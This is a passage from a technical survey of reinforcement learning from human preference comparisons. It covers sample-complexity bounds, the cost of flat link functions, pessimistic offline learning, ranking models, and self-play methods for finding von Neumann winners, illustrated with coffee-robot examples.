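over all $S$ states. The dueling bandit algorithm behind this figure also requires strong stochastic transitivity. If three policies are in descending order of value, the best must lead the worst by at least as much as it leads the middle one, and by at least as much as the middle one leads the worst. The earlier matrix in which A barely beats C, although B beats C 90% of the time, violates this condition.

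Xu and colleagues scale rewards so that an episode earns at most 1, and they count a state separately for each step at which it can occur. A process with 10 states at each of 5 steps therefore has $S = 50$. With two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 250,000 comparisons.

Any algorithm needs at least on the order of $SA/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, which is 10,000 in the example. This lower bound comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, and it carries over because a learner that sees rewards can simulate the rater. Suppose every trajectory earns either 1 or 0. The learner can pick whichever trajectory earned 1 and toss a coin if they tie, which gives a win probability of ½ plus half the difference in value. An algorithm that needed fewer comparisons would therefore violate the bound for observed rewards.

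The upper and lower bounds of Xu and colleagues differ by a factor of $H^2$. In 2020 this gap looked small, because the best algorithms for observed rewards also needed about $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues later proved a rate for observed rewards that comes to about $SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in these units, if no single step earns more than $1/H$. The two bounds do not settle whether comparisons need the extra factor of $H^2$.

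Without a simulator, the learner has to reach each state before it can compare actions there. Xu and colleagues invent a temporary reward of 1 for arriving at the state in question and let an ordinary algorithm maximise it. Whenever the agent arrives, it tries one of the two actions, and two arrivals make one comparison. The number of comparisons stays at $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$, but the number of steps in the environment grows to

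$$\frac{H^3S^2A}{\varepsilon^3} + \frac{H^3S^4A}{\varepsilon}.$$

Much of this is due to states that are hard to reach. If even the best policy reaches a state in only one episode out of a hundred, each visit takes a hundred episodes on average.

A variant of the algorithm spends the same number of episodes on every state and accepts lower accuracy at the states it seldom reaches. This reduces the first term to $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ but raises the number of comparisons to $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$. Xu and colleagues consider only the leading terms and describe the choice as a trade-off between steps and comparisons. In the example, however, the term $H^3S^4A/\varepsilon$ is about 16 billion and makes up most of both totals. The variant needs ten times as many comparisons from raters and reduces the number of steps by less than 4%. The reduction in steps becomes substantial only when ε is well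 below $1/S$, which is 0.02 here.

In their experiments on a small grid where no route earns more than ⅔, the algorithm almost always found the exact best policy with nearly noiseless raters, but its results varied widely at $\eta = 1$. At that setting, a route whose reward exceeds another's by ⅓ wins only 58% of the comparisons.

### A linear score for whole trajectories

The backward search assumes that the reward is a sum over steps. Pacchiano and colleagues let the reward depend on the whole trajectory, but there are far too many trajectories to learn a separate reward for each. They therefore assume that the learner knows $d$ numerical features $\phi(\tau)$ of every trajectory and that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(\tau) = \langle w^\star, \phi(\tau)\rangle$, with unknown weights $w^\star$. For the customer who dislikes repetition, one feature could count how often the same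 dish appears. A logistic link turns differences in reward into preference probabilities.

When the learner knows the transition probabilities, each round has three steps:

1. Fit the weights to all the verdicts so far by maximum likelihood, and construct a confidence set, an ellipsoid around the estimate that contains the true weights with high probability.
2. Discard every policy whose estimated deficit against some other policy is larger than the uncertainty in that estimate.
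3. From the policies that remain, run the pair whose difference in reward is most uncertain, and ask which trajectory is better.

Write $u_k$ for the uncertainty about the pair in round $k$. With high probability the optimal policy is never discarded. Neither of the two chosen policies was discarded either, so each falls short of the optimum by at most about twice the uncertainty in the difference between them. That uncertainty is at most $u_k$, because the algorithm chose the most uncertain pair. Every comparison also shrinks the confidence set in the direction that it tests. There are only $d$ directions, so the squares $u_k^2$ add up to about $\kappa^2d^2$ over $K$ rounds, where κ is the reciprocal of the link function's smallest slope. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

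$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k \;\le\; \sqrt{K\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k^2} \;\approx\; \kappa d\sqrt{K},$$

which bounds the regret in units of reward. An average shortfall of ε therefore takes about $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons.

If the learner must also learn the transition probabilities, the regret bound has additional terms of order $H^2\sqrt{SAdK}$ and $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AdK}$. These still grow like $\sqrt{K}$, but unlike the bound for known transitions, they depend on the numbers of states and actions.

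Even learners that observe rewards have a regret of order $d\sqrt{K}$ on the hardest linear problems, so using comparisons here increases regret mainly through κ. The guarantee does not cover computing time. The second and third steps search over all policies that may depend on the past, whose number grows faster than exponentially with episode length.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang and colleagues avoid designing a new learning algorithm. They place an interface between the raters and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards. The interface stores one trajectory, $\tau_0$, and keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory $\tau$, there are two possibilities:

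- If all the functions in the set give nearly the same value for $r(\tau) - r(\tau_0)$, the interface returns that value and asks nobody.
- If they disagree, raters compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times. The interface converts the win frequency into a difference in reward through the link function, returns it, and removes the reward functions that no longer fit.

The number of comparisons is the number of disagreements times the number of comparisons needed to resolve each one. The eluder dimension, $d$, limits the number of disagreements. It is the length of the longest sequence of trajectories in which no trajectory's reward can be predicted from the rewards of those before it. For a reward that is linear in some features, $d$ is about the number of features. Resolving one disagreement takes about $d/(\alpha^2\varepsilon_0^2)$ comparisons, where $\varepsilon_0$ is the error that the ordinary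 algorithm tolerates and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link function over the relevant range. The total is about $d^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon_0^2)$.

Their result for finite state and action spaces concerns raters who compare single steps. The rater has to judge the immediate reward of one action in one state and ignore its consequences, which is a different task from judging two finished attempts. There are $SA$ rewards to learn, so $d$ is about $SA$, and each may be wrong by about $\varepsilon/H$ because errors add up over the episode. With a suitable ordinary algorithm, the learner needs about

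$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{episodes} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{H^2S^2A^2}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}\ \text{comparisons}.$$

In these formulas, $S$ is the number of states at each step. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the total reward for an episode is at most $H$.

The number of episodes matches the best possible rate for a learner that observes every reward. The number of comparisons is different because the learner needs episodes to learn where actions lead and comparisons to learn how much reward each step gives.

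The number of comparisons can still be large. With 10 states, 2 actions, 5 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the formulas give 10,000 episodes and $40{,}000/\alpha^2$ comparisons, which is about a million under the Bradley-Terry model with $\eta = 1$. The separation helps when the reward is much simpler than the environment. If the reward depends on only three known features of a step, the number of comparisons falls to about 23,000, regardless of the number of states.

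Two obvious alternatives lack this advantage. A learner could ask raters about every trajectory it produces, but then the raters' work grows with the amount of exploration, and training has to stop for each answer. It could instead learn the whole reward function before optimising, but without good existing data it would first have to visit every part of the environment that might matter, which Wang and colleagues note is at least as hard as reinforcement learning.

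The interface is wasteful when raters compare whole trajectories, because the number of comparisons in the corresponding bound grows like $d^3$. Wang and colleagues improve on this with an optimistic likelihood method. It keeps every combination of reward function and transition probabilities that explains the data almost as well as the best one does. In each round, it finds the combination that promises the highest value relative to $\tau_0$ and runs the policy that would achieve it. If the promise is true, the policy is optimal. Otherwise, the policy leads to places where the combination makes wrong predictions, and the new data help to rule it out. The number of comparisons has two parts, one for learning the transition probabilities and one for learning the reward,

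$$\frac{H^2 d\,\ln N}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions. This is linear in $d$, but the method asks for a comparison in every round, so the raters' work again depends on how hard the environment is to explore.

### The cost of a flat link function

The slope constant α appears in these bounds because the learner observes win frequencies but needs rewards. Where the link function has slope $s$, an error of $x$ in the win probability becomes an error of about $x/s$ in the reward difference. To know the difference to within $\varepsilon_0$, the learner must know the win probability to within $s\varepsilon_0$, which takes at most about $1/(s\varepsilon_0)^2$ comparisons. The bounds use the smallest possible slope, α, which is the reciprocal of κ. For the Bradley-Terry model with $\eta = 1$, α shrinks quickly as the largest possible reward difference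 grows.

| Largest difference in reward | α | 1/α | 1/α² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 5.1 | 26 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 9.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 490,000,000 |

The method of proof accounts for some of these comparisons. When one trajectory almost always wins, the win frequency varies little from sample to sample. For the logistic link with $\eta = 1$, the variance of a single verdict equals the slope, so the number of comparisons needed for a small $\varepsilon_0$ is closer to $1/(\alpha\varepsilon_0^2)$. At a difference of 10, this reduces the factor multiplying $1/\varepsilon_0^2$ from 490 million to 22,000. The factor still grows exponentially with the difference and reaches about 490 million at a difference of 20.

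More reliable raters can make these bounds worse. With differences of up to 10, the factor $1/\alpha^2$ is about 2,000 for raters with $\eta = 0.15$ and 490 million for raters with $\eta = 1$. The more reliable raters answer nearly unanimously, so the learner can't tell a large difference from a very large one.

Much of the trouble comes from the choice of opponent. If two trajectories are 9 and 10 units ahead of $\tau_0$, the learner would have to compare each of them with $\tau_0$ about 111,000 times before the expected gap between their win frequencies reached two standard errors. If it compares them with each other instead, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons give equally strong evidence.

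### Choosing closely matched opponents

Work on language models in 2025 used this observation to remove the exponential factor for one-step problems, in which a policy gives a single response to a prompt. Bounds that grow like $\sqrt{K}$ already existed for these problems, but the constant multiplying $\sqrt{K}$ can be enormous. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an optimistic algorithm called VPO, whose regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$, as it does for standard algorithms with numerical rewards. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar bound under what it calls mild assumptions.

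Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that in this case the constant reflects a real weakness. VPO draws both responses from its current policy. It favours reward functions that imply a large possible improvement over a fixed calibration policy, which serves as the zero point for rewards. Suppose there are three responses, the best has reward 1 and the others 0, and the calibration policy always gives the best one. If the first comparison happens to leave out the best response, the data are consistent with a reward function that rates it very low. That reward function also implies the largest possible improvement, so VPO adopts it, avoids the best response and keeps comparing the other two with each other.

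With probability at least 0.16, the shortfall stays above ½ for $\tfrac12 e^{R/\beta}$ rounds, where $R$ is the largest possible reward and β is the weight of the penalty for departing from a reference policy. If $R/\beta = 20$, that is about 240 million rounds.

Drawing one of the two responses from the reference policy leads to the same difficulty as using the fixed trajectory $\tau_0$. Li and Yan consider a reference policy that nearly always gives a response worth 0, while the two alternatives are worth $R$ and $R-2$. Both alternatives beat that response in almost every comparison, so if the reference policy is poor enough, the algorithm may treat them as equally good for a number of rounds that is exponential in $R$.

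Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *Human-in-the-loop*, solve this problem in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* by replacing the opponent from time to time. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, divides learning into about $R$ intervals, where $R$ is the range of the reward. During each interval, one response in every comparison comes from a fixed opponent policy, and the learner looks for a policy that beats it as often as possible. The policy it finds becomes the opponent for the next interval.

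The argument for the algorithm covers weak and strong opponents separately. If the opponent is far below the best policy, its comparisons are bad at ranking good responses, but the learner can still improve on it. Since a high win rate implies a clear lead in reward, the opponent gains at least a constant amount per interval until it is close to the top. From then on, comparisons with it are informative. Let $y'$ be the opponent's response, $y^\star$ the best response and $y$ any response that is at most 1 unit better than $y'$. Chen and colleagues prove that

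$$r(y^\star) - r(y) \;\le\; 20R\,\big[P(y^\star \succ y') - P(y \succ y')\big].$$

A small shortfall in win probability now implies a small shortfall in reward, and the conversion factor is proportional to $R$ instead of exponential in $R$.

In total, SE-POPO needs about $dR^7\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. At $R = 10$, the factor $R^7$ is 10 million, which is better than 490 million but much worse than the 22,000 that a sharper analysis of the fixed opponent suggests. It falls below $e^R$ only when $R$ exceeds about 21. The theorem in the main text also assumes that win probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. A reward that is linear in a few features does not usually produce win probabilities that are linear in those same features, because the logistic function is curved.

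Li and Yan compare each new policy with the one from the round before and measure promised improvements against the current policy, so the opponent changes in every round. For $A$ options, no prompts and no penalty for leaving the reference policy, they prove a regret bound of order

$$\big(A^{3/2}R^{3/2} + A^2R\big)\sqrt{K}.$$

The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy then grows like $R^3$ instead of $R^7$. However, the bound treats all the options as unrelated, which makes it useless if every possible text counts as a separate option. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that, like SE-POPO, minimises regret in win probability to avoid the exponential factor.

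Chen and colleagues also tested a simplified version of SE-POPO on a language model with 8 billion parameters, using a reward model in place of human raters. After three rounds of training, its responses to new prompts had a win rate of 73.3%, against 73.0% for XPO, an earlier optimistic method, and 72.4% for a method without deliberate exploration. These differences are small, and three rounds are too few to test a claim about exponential growth. A separate experiment tested the choice of opponent more directly, and its result agrees in direction with the theory. Training on comparisons between two responses from the current policy led to a win rate of 91.2% against the initial model, compared with 89.4% when the initial model was the opponent in training.

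Chen and colleagues leave the extension to several steps open. Chance makes this extension harder because the value of a policy can depend on the exact size of a very large difference in reward. When the coffee robot meets a crowd, pushing through is better than waiting if the penalty for a scalding is 17 and worse if it is 19. Under the Bradley-Terry model with $\eta = 1$, raters would prefer a scalding to a cold coffee about once in 24 million comparisons if the penalty is 17 and once in 178 million if it is 19. Comparing a scalding with a different outcome would not help, since cold coffee is already the closest one. Any method that compares single trajectories would therefore need millions of comparisons. Comparing batches would help, and so would an outcome about halfway between a scalding and a cold coffee.

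### Learning from a fixed dataset

Often the comparisons already exist and the learner cannot ask for more. The natural method, fitting a reward by maximum likelihood and choosing the policy that maximises it, can fail however large the dataset is.

Suppose a dataset contains a million comparisons of hot coffee with lukewarm coffee, and one comparison of iced coffee with hot coffee. The true reward of iced coffee is 1 unit lower than that of hot coffee, but iced coffee still has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood estimation gives iced coffee the largest reward the model allows, and a robot that maximizes the estimated reward serves iced coffee every day. More comparisons of hot with lukewarm coffee would leave the probability of this mistake at 27%.

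The remedy is pessimism, which Banghua Zhu and colleagues and Wenhao Zhan and colleagues developed for preference data in 2023. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of reward functions that the data do not rule out, and let $\mu$ be some fixed policy for comparison. The learner chooses the policy with the best guaranteed improvement over $\mu$:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r \in \mathcal{C}}\big(V_r^{\pi} - V_r^{\mu}\big).$$

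The fixed policy is necessary because comparisons cannot determine a constant added to every trajectory's reward. In the example, suppose $\mu$ always serves hot coffee. After iced coffee wins one comparison, it could still be 2.9 units worse than hot coffee at the 5% level, so a pessimistic robot keeps serving hot coffee.

A short argument shows what the method achieves. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains the true reward, the true improvement of $\hat\pi$ over $\mu$ is at least its guaranteed improvement, which is at least the guaranteed improvement of the optimal policy, because the learner chose the policy with the largest one. Therefore

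$$V^{\pi^\star} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{C}}\Big[\big(V^{\pi^\star} - V^{\mu}\big) - \big(V_r^{\pi^\star} - V_r^{\mu}\big)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about how much better the optimal policy is than $\mu$, and it no longer includes uncertainty about other policies. The coverage condition therefore requires the dataset to contain enough information to compare the optimal policy with $\mu$, but the dataset need not contain information about bad policies. If a fixed share of the comparisons provides the required information, the shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ comparisons. If iced coffee had been the best drink, one comparison would not have been enough for either method.

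When episodes have several steps, the data can include every step of the optimal trajectory and still not show which trajectory is optimal. Suppose the agent chooses $x$ or $x'$ and then $y$ or $y'$, and raters have only compared $(x, y')$ with $(x', y)$ and found them equally good. They would give this answer if $x$ and $y$ were each worth 1 and the others 0, which would make $(x, y)$ the best trajectory. They would also give it if $x'$ and $y'$ were each worth 1 and the others 0, which would make $(x', y')$ the best. A learner that observed the reward of each step could tell these cases apart.

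Working with the set $\mathcal{C}$ directly is difficult for large models. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* describes a version of VPO for fixed datasets that avoids doing so. When the algorithm fits the reward, it adds a penalty proportional to the highest value that any policy could achieve under that reward. This makes the fitted reward less likely to predict improvements that the data do not support. When VPO can collect new comparisons, it reverses the sign of this term, which becomes a bonus for promising possibilities that the new comparisons can test.

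Pessimism does not remove the slope constant. The learner can't choose closely matched responses to compare after data collection, so a dataset that pairs good responses mostly with terrible ones contains little information about which good response is best.

### Ranking more than two trajectories

Raters can also rank a longer list. The usual model is the Plackett-Luce model, in which the rater picks the best item first, then the best of the rest, and so on. Each pick has a probability proportional to $e^{\eta r(\tau)}$ among the items that remain. With two items this is the Bradley-Terry model. For the three coffees worth 2, 1 and 0, the probability of the correct ranking at $\eta = 1$ is

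$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e+1}\times\frac{e}{e+1} \approx 0.665 \times 0.731 \approx 0.49.$$

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the developers of the Starling language models trained with a loss function based on this model.

Under the Plackett-Luce model, the outcomes within separate pairs of a list are independent, which lets Wang and colleagues obtain many comparisons from one ranking. Their interface needs repeated comparisons of $\tau$ with $\tau_0$, so it can ask the rater to rank a list of $L$ items, all copies of these two trajectories, and obtain $L/2$ independent comparisons. This divides the number of queries by about $L$, until a single list provides all the comparisons needed for one disagreement.

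They doubt that the saving is real, because nobody would rank several copies of the same two items independently. The interface has a similar problem even without lists. A rater who sees the same pair again will probably repeat the earlier answer, so the repeated verdicts would have to come from different people. A ranking also takes more effort than a comparison. Sorting eight items can require 16 pairwise decisions, but the argument relies on only four verdicts from the result.

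### Are comparisons harder to learn from than rewards?

The table lists the main bounds. Xu and colleagues scale the total reward to at most 1 and count states separately for each step. In the units Wang and colleagues use, Xu and colleagues' lower bound becomes $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ and their upper bound becomes $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$.

| Result | What raters compare | Preference model and main assumptions | Bound |
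|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, lower bound | Trajectories | Assumption 1 | $SA/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons |
| Xu and colleagues, backward search | Partial trajectories from the same state | Assumption 1 and strong stochastic transitivity | $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Whole trajectories | Logistic link, reward linear in $d$ features, known transitions | Regret $\kappa d\sqrt{K}$ |
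| Wang and colleagues, interface | Single steps | Known link with slope at least α | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons |
| Wang and colleagues, optimistic likelihood | Whole trajectories | Known link with slope at least α, $N$ candidate rewards | $H^2d\ln N/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons, plus those for learning transitions |
| Chen and colleagues, SE-POPO | Two responses to a prompt | Bradley-Terry, win probabilities linear in $d$ features | $dR^7\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons |
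| Li and Yan | Two of $A$ options | Bradley-Terry, no prompts, no penalty | Regret $(A^{3/2}R^{3/2}+A^2R)\sqrt{K}$ |
| Pessimistic maximum likelihood | Fixed dataset | Known link, data cover the optimal policy | Shortfall of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ |

When all reward differences are small compared with the raters' noise scale, learning from comparisons is not much harder than learning from rewards. The number of comparisons needed still grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, and in the result for single steps, the learner needs no more episodes than if it saw the rewards. When reward differences are large, learning from comparisons can be exponentially harder. A learner can avoid this in one-step problems by comparing options with similar rewards, but sometimes cannot when chance can lead to outcomes of very different value, as in the scalding example.

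## What can be guaranteed when no reward function explains the preferences?

The algorithms for hidden rewards estimate a reward and then look for the policy with the highest value. When preferences are cyclic, there is no reward to estimate, so the learner instead looks for a von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The duality gap measures how far a policy is from being a von Neumann winner. A policy with a gap of 0.1 loses at most 55% of its comparisons with any opponent. The main bounds grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$, as they do for hidden rewards, but the algorithms that allow the widest range of preferences are the hardest to run.

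### A game between two copies of the environment

Wang and colleagues turn the search into a game between two players, each acting in its own copy of the environment. After $H$ steps, a rater compares the two trajectories. The first player receives 1 if its trajectory wins and 0 if it loses, and the second player receives the opposite. The first player's expected payoff is therefore $P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2)$.

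If neither player can gain by changing its own policy, both policies are von Neumann winners (Proposition 11). Because the game is symmetric, each policy wins half the time against the other, and no opponent can win more than half the time against either.

Each player may observe only its own copy. In the earlier cyclic matrix, where C beats A 60% of the time, a player who saw the other choose A would answer with C. An equilibrium that relied on such replies would be useless in deployment, because a deployed policy has no opponent to observe.

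### Two learners that adapt to each other

The learner can find such an equilibrium by running two algorithms designed for changing rewards against each other. As shown earlier, if each has regret of at most $\delta$ per round, the average of either algorithm's policies has a duality gap of at most $4\delta$.

Theorem 12 of Wang and colleagues puts this in terms of the number of rounds. If the regret of each algorithm is at most $\beta K^{1-c}$ with high probability, for some $c$ between 0 and 1, then

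$$K = \left(\frac{4\beta}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/c}$$

rounds are enough for a gap of $\varepsilon$, again with high probability. For a regret of $10\sqrt{K}$ and a gap of 0.1, we have $\beta = 10$ and $c = ½$, so $K = 400^2 = 160{,}000$. Each round takes one comparison and one episode per player, which makes 160,000 comparisons and 320,000 episodes.

With finitely many states and actions, Wang and colleagues use an algorithm from 2019 whose regret is about $\sqrt{S^2AH^3K}$. The learner then needs about

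$$\frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, or 2.5 million for 10 states, 2 actions, 5 steps and a gap of 0.1. For environments with infinitely many states whose transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, they use an algorithm from 2023 with regret of about $dH^2K^{6/7}$. Since $c$ is now only 1/7, the number of comparisons grows to $d^7H^{14}/\varepsilon^7$. Halving the gap multiplies it by 128 instead of 4, and with 3 features, 5 steps and a gap of 0.1 it is about $10^{20}$. The theorem accepts any algorithm for changing rewards, so a smaller regret bound for that problem would immediately improve the result.

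### Why the rater may look only at the final state

Algorithms that handle changing rewards need a reward for each step that depends only on the current state and action. The two-player game meets this requirement if raters judge only how an episode ends. Each final state then has some average chance of winning against a given opponent, and that chance can serve as the reward for ending there, with zero reward for all earlier steps.

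If raters judge the whole trajectory, its chance of winning may depend on any combination of its events and need not be a sum of per-step rewards. The regret bound's benchmark also fails, because it includes only policies that depend on the current state, and the best reply to an opponent may now need memory. When preferences depend only on the final state, there is always a best reply that needs no memory.

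One could add the whole history to the state, so that the final state contains the trajectory. The process with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps would then have 3.2 million final states, and the bound grows with the square of the number of states. A short summary of the history is more practical. If raters care only about the final state and whether the coffee robot scalded anybody on the way, it is enough to add one yes-or-no variable, which doubles the number of states and quadruples the bound.

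### No slope constant

The bounds for hidden rewards included a constant that depends on the flattest part of the link function and can make the bounds exponentially large. The bounds here don't need that constant, because the learner never converts win probabilities into rewards.

This can help even when a hidden reward does exist. Suppose that the environment is deterministic, raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with $\eta = 1$, and trajectory rewards span a range of $R$. The logistic curve is concave above zero, so the best trajectory beats one that is $x$ units worse with probability at least

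$$\tfrac12 + \frac{x}{R}\Big(\sigma(R) - \tfrac12\Big).$$

If a policy has duality gap $\varepsilon$, averaging over its trajectories shows that its value is at most $R\varepsilon/(2\sigma(R)-1)$ below the best. For $R = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 1 unit. The number of comparisons the two-learner method needs to reach a fixed accuracy in reward therefore grows like $R^2$ when $R$ is large. The argument fails when chance affects outcomes, because the von Neumann winner may then have a much lower value than the best policy, as with the risky and steady policies.

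### Optimistic likelihood for whole trajectories

For preferences over whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues adapt the optimistic likelihood method. The combinations that it keeps now pair a model of the environment with a preference table instead of a reward function. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the policy and the combination with the highest guaranteed win probability, meaning the win probability against the strongest opponent.
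2. Find the opponent and the combination under which that policy does worst.
3. Run both policies, ask a rater which trajectory is better, and discard the combinations that no longer fit. In some environments the learner must also run extra exploratory episodes.

The final policy is the average of those chosen in the first step.

To see why this works, suppose the true combination is still in the set. The guarantee in the first step is then at least ½, since a von Neumann winner achieves that much under the true combination. The estimate in the second step is no higher than the policy's true win probability against its strongest opponent. The policy's real deficit is therefore at most the difference between the two estimates. If that difference is large, the two combinations make conflicting predictions about the pair of policies the learner is about to run, so the results will be evidence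 against at least one of them.

In problems that need only one exploratory policy per round, the number of rounds is about

$$\frac{d_P \ln N_P + d_M \ln N_M}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $N_P$ is the number of candidate environment models and $N_M$ is the number of candidate preference tables. $d_M$ is the eluder dimension of the preference tables, and $d_P$ is a similar measure for the environment models. The result also covers many environments in which the agent sees only part of the state.

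The preference term is small only if preferences have structure. The 3.2 million trajectories in the example form about 5 trillion pairs, and without structure each pair has its own unknown probability. If raters distinguish only 10 kinds of trajectory, there are 45 unknown probabilities. Both $d_M$ and $\ln N_M$ are then about 45, apart from logarithmic factors, so the preference term is about 200,000 for a gap of 0.1.

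Chen and colleagues had already proposed an optimistic algorithm for trajectory preferences in 2022, which they describe as the first with theoretical guarantees for general function approximation. It fits the environment model by value-targeted regression, which judges a model by how well it predicts the average of a value function at the next state, rather than the full distribution of next states. It then plans optimistically to choose exploratory policies.

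This 2022 work appears to require a Condorcet winner, but one always exists because policies are allowed to be random. Its guarantee is still weaker than a small duality gap, because every policy in the cyclic matrix has zero regret under its measure.

### One learner that plays against itself

Running two learners takes twice the memory, and training two large neural networks against each other is often unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) show in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one learner is enough, using a method they call Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO).

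Their proof starts with two identical learners. Because the game is symmetric, both face the same rewards, make the same update and remain identical in the next round, so the second learner is redundant. A direct calculation gives the same guarantee. Let $\pi_t$ be the learner's policy in round $t$, and reward every policy by its win probability against $\pi_t$. The learner ties with itself, so it earns exactly ½ per round. If its regret after $T$ rounds is $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$, then

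$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(\pi \succ \pi_t) \;\le\; \frac{T}{2} + \mathrm{Reg}(T).$$

Dividing by $T$ shows that no policy beats the average policy with probability above $½ + \mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$, so the average policy's duality gap is at most $2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$. With a regret of $10\sqrt{T}$, this guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after 40,000 rounds, a quarter of the number in Theorem 12. The two-learner proof gives a looser bound because its limit on one policy includes the errors of both learners.

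The reward has to change as the policy changes. Swamy and colleagues give an example in which $a$ beats $b$ 70% of the time, $b$ always beats $c$, and $c$ always beats $a$. The von Neumann winner plays them with probabilities 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would rank $b$ highest, because $b$ wins 65% of its comparisons. A learner that maximised that reward would always play $b$ and lose 70% of its comparisons with $a$. Under SPO, playing $b$ too often raises the reward of $a$, so the learner plays $a$ more, which raises the reward of $c$, and so on around the cycle.

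The version that Swamy and colleagues run in practice works as follows:

1. Run the current policy for one episode.
2. Compare the new trajectory with each of the most recent ones, typically 10, and use the average result as its reward.
3. Divide that reward equally among the steps of the episode, which leaves the total unchanged.
4. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and replace the oldest stored trajectory with the new one.

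Human raters can't answer after every episode, so the learner may also keep its policy fixed while it collects a batch of comparisons. The guarantee still holds if the batch is smaller than about $\sqrt{T}$ comparisons in a run of $T$ rounds, or about 200 comparisons in 40,000 rounds.

### What the theorems for self-play cover

The basic theorem assumes that the learner sees exact win rates. Swamy and colleagues extend it to single comparisons for a finite list of $N$ policies. The standard algorithm they use has regret of about $\sqrt{NT\ln N}$, so a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes about $N\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. For 1,000 policies and a gap of 0.1, that is about 700,000. Estimating all 499,500 win probabilities separately to the same accuracy would take about 50 million, so the learner can find the winner without learning most of the win probabilities. But the result treats the policies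 as unrelated, so the number of comparisons grows with $N$ and would be impractical for a list of $2^{50}$ policies.

For several steps, they let the learner adjust its action probabilities separately after every possible history. This allows preferences over whole trajectories, and the duality gap after $T$ iterations is at most

$$H\sqrt{\frac{2\ln A}{T}}.$$

(The paper's figure is twice as large because it measures preferences from −1 to 1.) With 2 actions and 5 steps, about 3,500 iterations give a gap of 0.1, regardless of the number of states. However, each iteration requires exact win rates after every history, and with 10 states the agent must act at about 1.7 million histories. The bound on iterations is therefore not a bound on the number of comparisons raters would have to make. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts an algorithm's updates separately from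 its queries to raters.

Swamy and colleagues also prove that self-play converges faster, with a gap of order $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$, if the best policy's lead over every other policy is larger than any lead among the rest. This condition is stricter than the existence of a reward function, although they describe the result as covering that case. For example, if four deterministic policies have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the best leads the second by 1, but the second leads the last by 2, so the condition fails.

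### Experiments with cyclic preferences

In the first experiment, three groups of simulated raters each had a preference between two of three options and were otherwise indifferent. Together, these preferences formed a cycle. The von Neumann winner is easy to compute here, because it plays each option with a probability equal to the population share of the group with a preference between the other two. If the groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the population, the three options have those same probabilities. Swamy and colleagues ran SPO for 50 million steps with several sets of group sizes, and its choices, averaged over the whole run, almost exactly matched the correct probabilities. This confirms that SPO can find the correct mixture, but it is little evidence of efficiency, since a linear programme would solve the problem at once.

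The second experiment used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. A trajectory lost to any trajectory that ended within a 45-degree slice just ahead of it, as seen from the starting point, so the preferences were cyclic. This comparison of angles had a weight of 0.7, and the other 0.3 rewarded distance from the start, up to 10. By symmetry, a von Neumann winner should spread its final positions evenly around the starting point, but not close to it. During training, the robot's final position repeatedly swept around a circle with a radius of about 10.

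The result matches the theorem, which concerns the average of the policies. It also shows a weakness of the practical algorithm, which returns the single policy that does best on validation data. A policy that always ends at one point on the circle loses the angular comparison to one that ends slightly further round. To benefit from the theorem, one would have to store many policies from training and choose among them at random.

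### Experiments with whole-trajectory preferences

In another set of tasks, simulated robots had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the total for the last quarter of the episode below a cap. Any trajectory that exceeded the cap ranked below every trajectory that did not. A robot that earned reward at a steady rate and just met the cap would earn four times the cap over the episode. To earn more than that without exceeding the cap, a robot must earn quickly at first and then slow down.

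SPO consistently passed that threshold, but the baseline, which kept fitting a reward model to new comparisons during training, never did. SPO had to make the robot's early and late behaviour differ using a policy that, like the baseline's, depended only on the current state.

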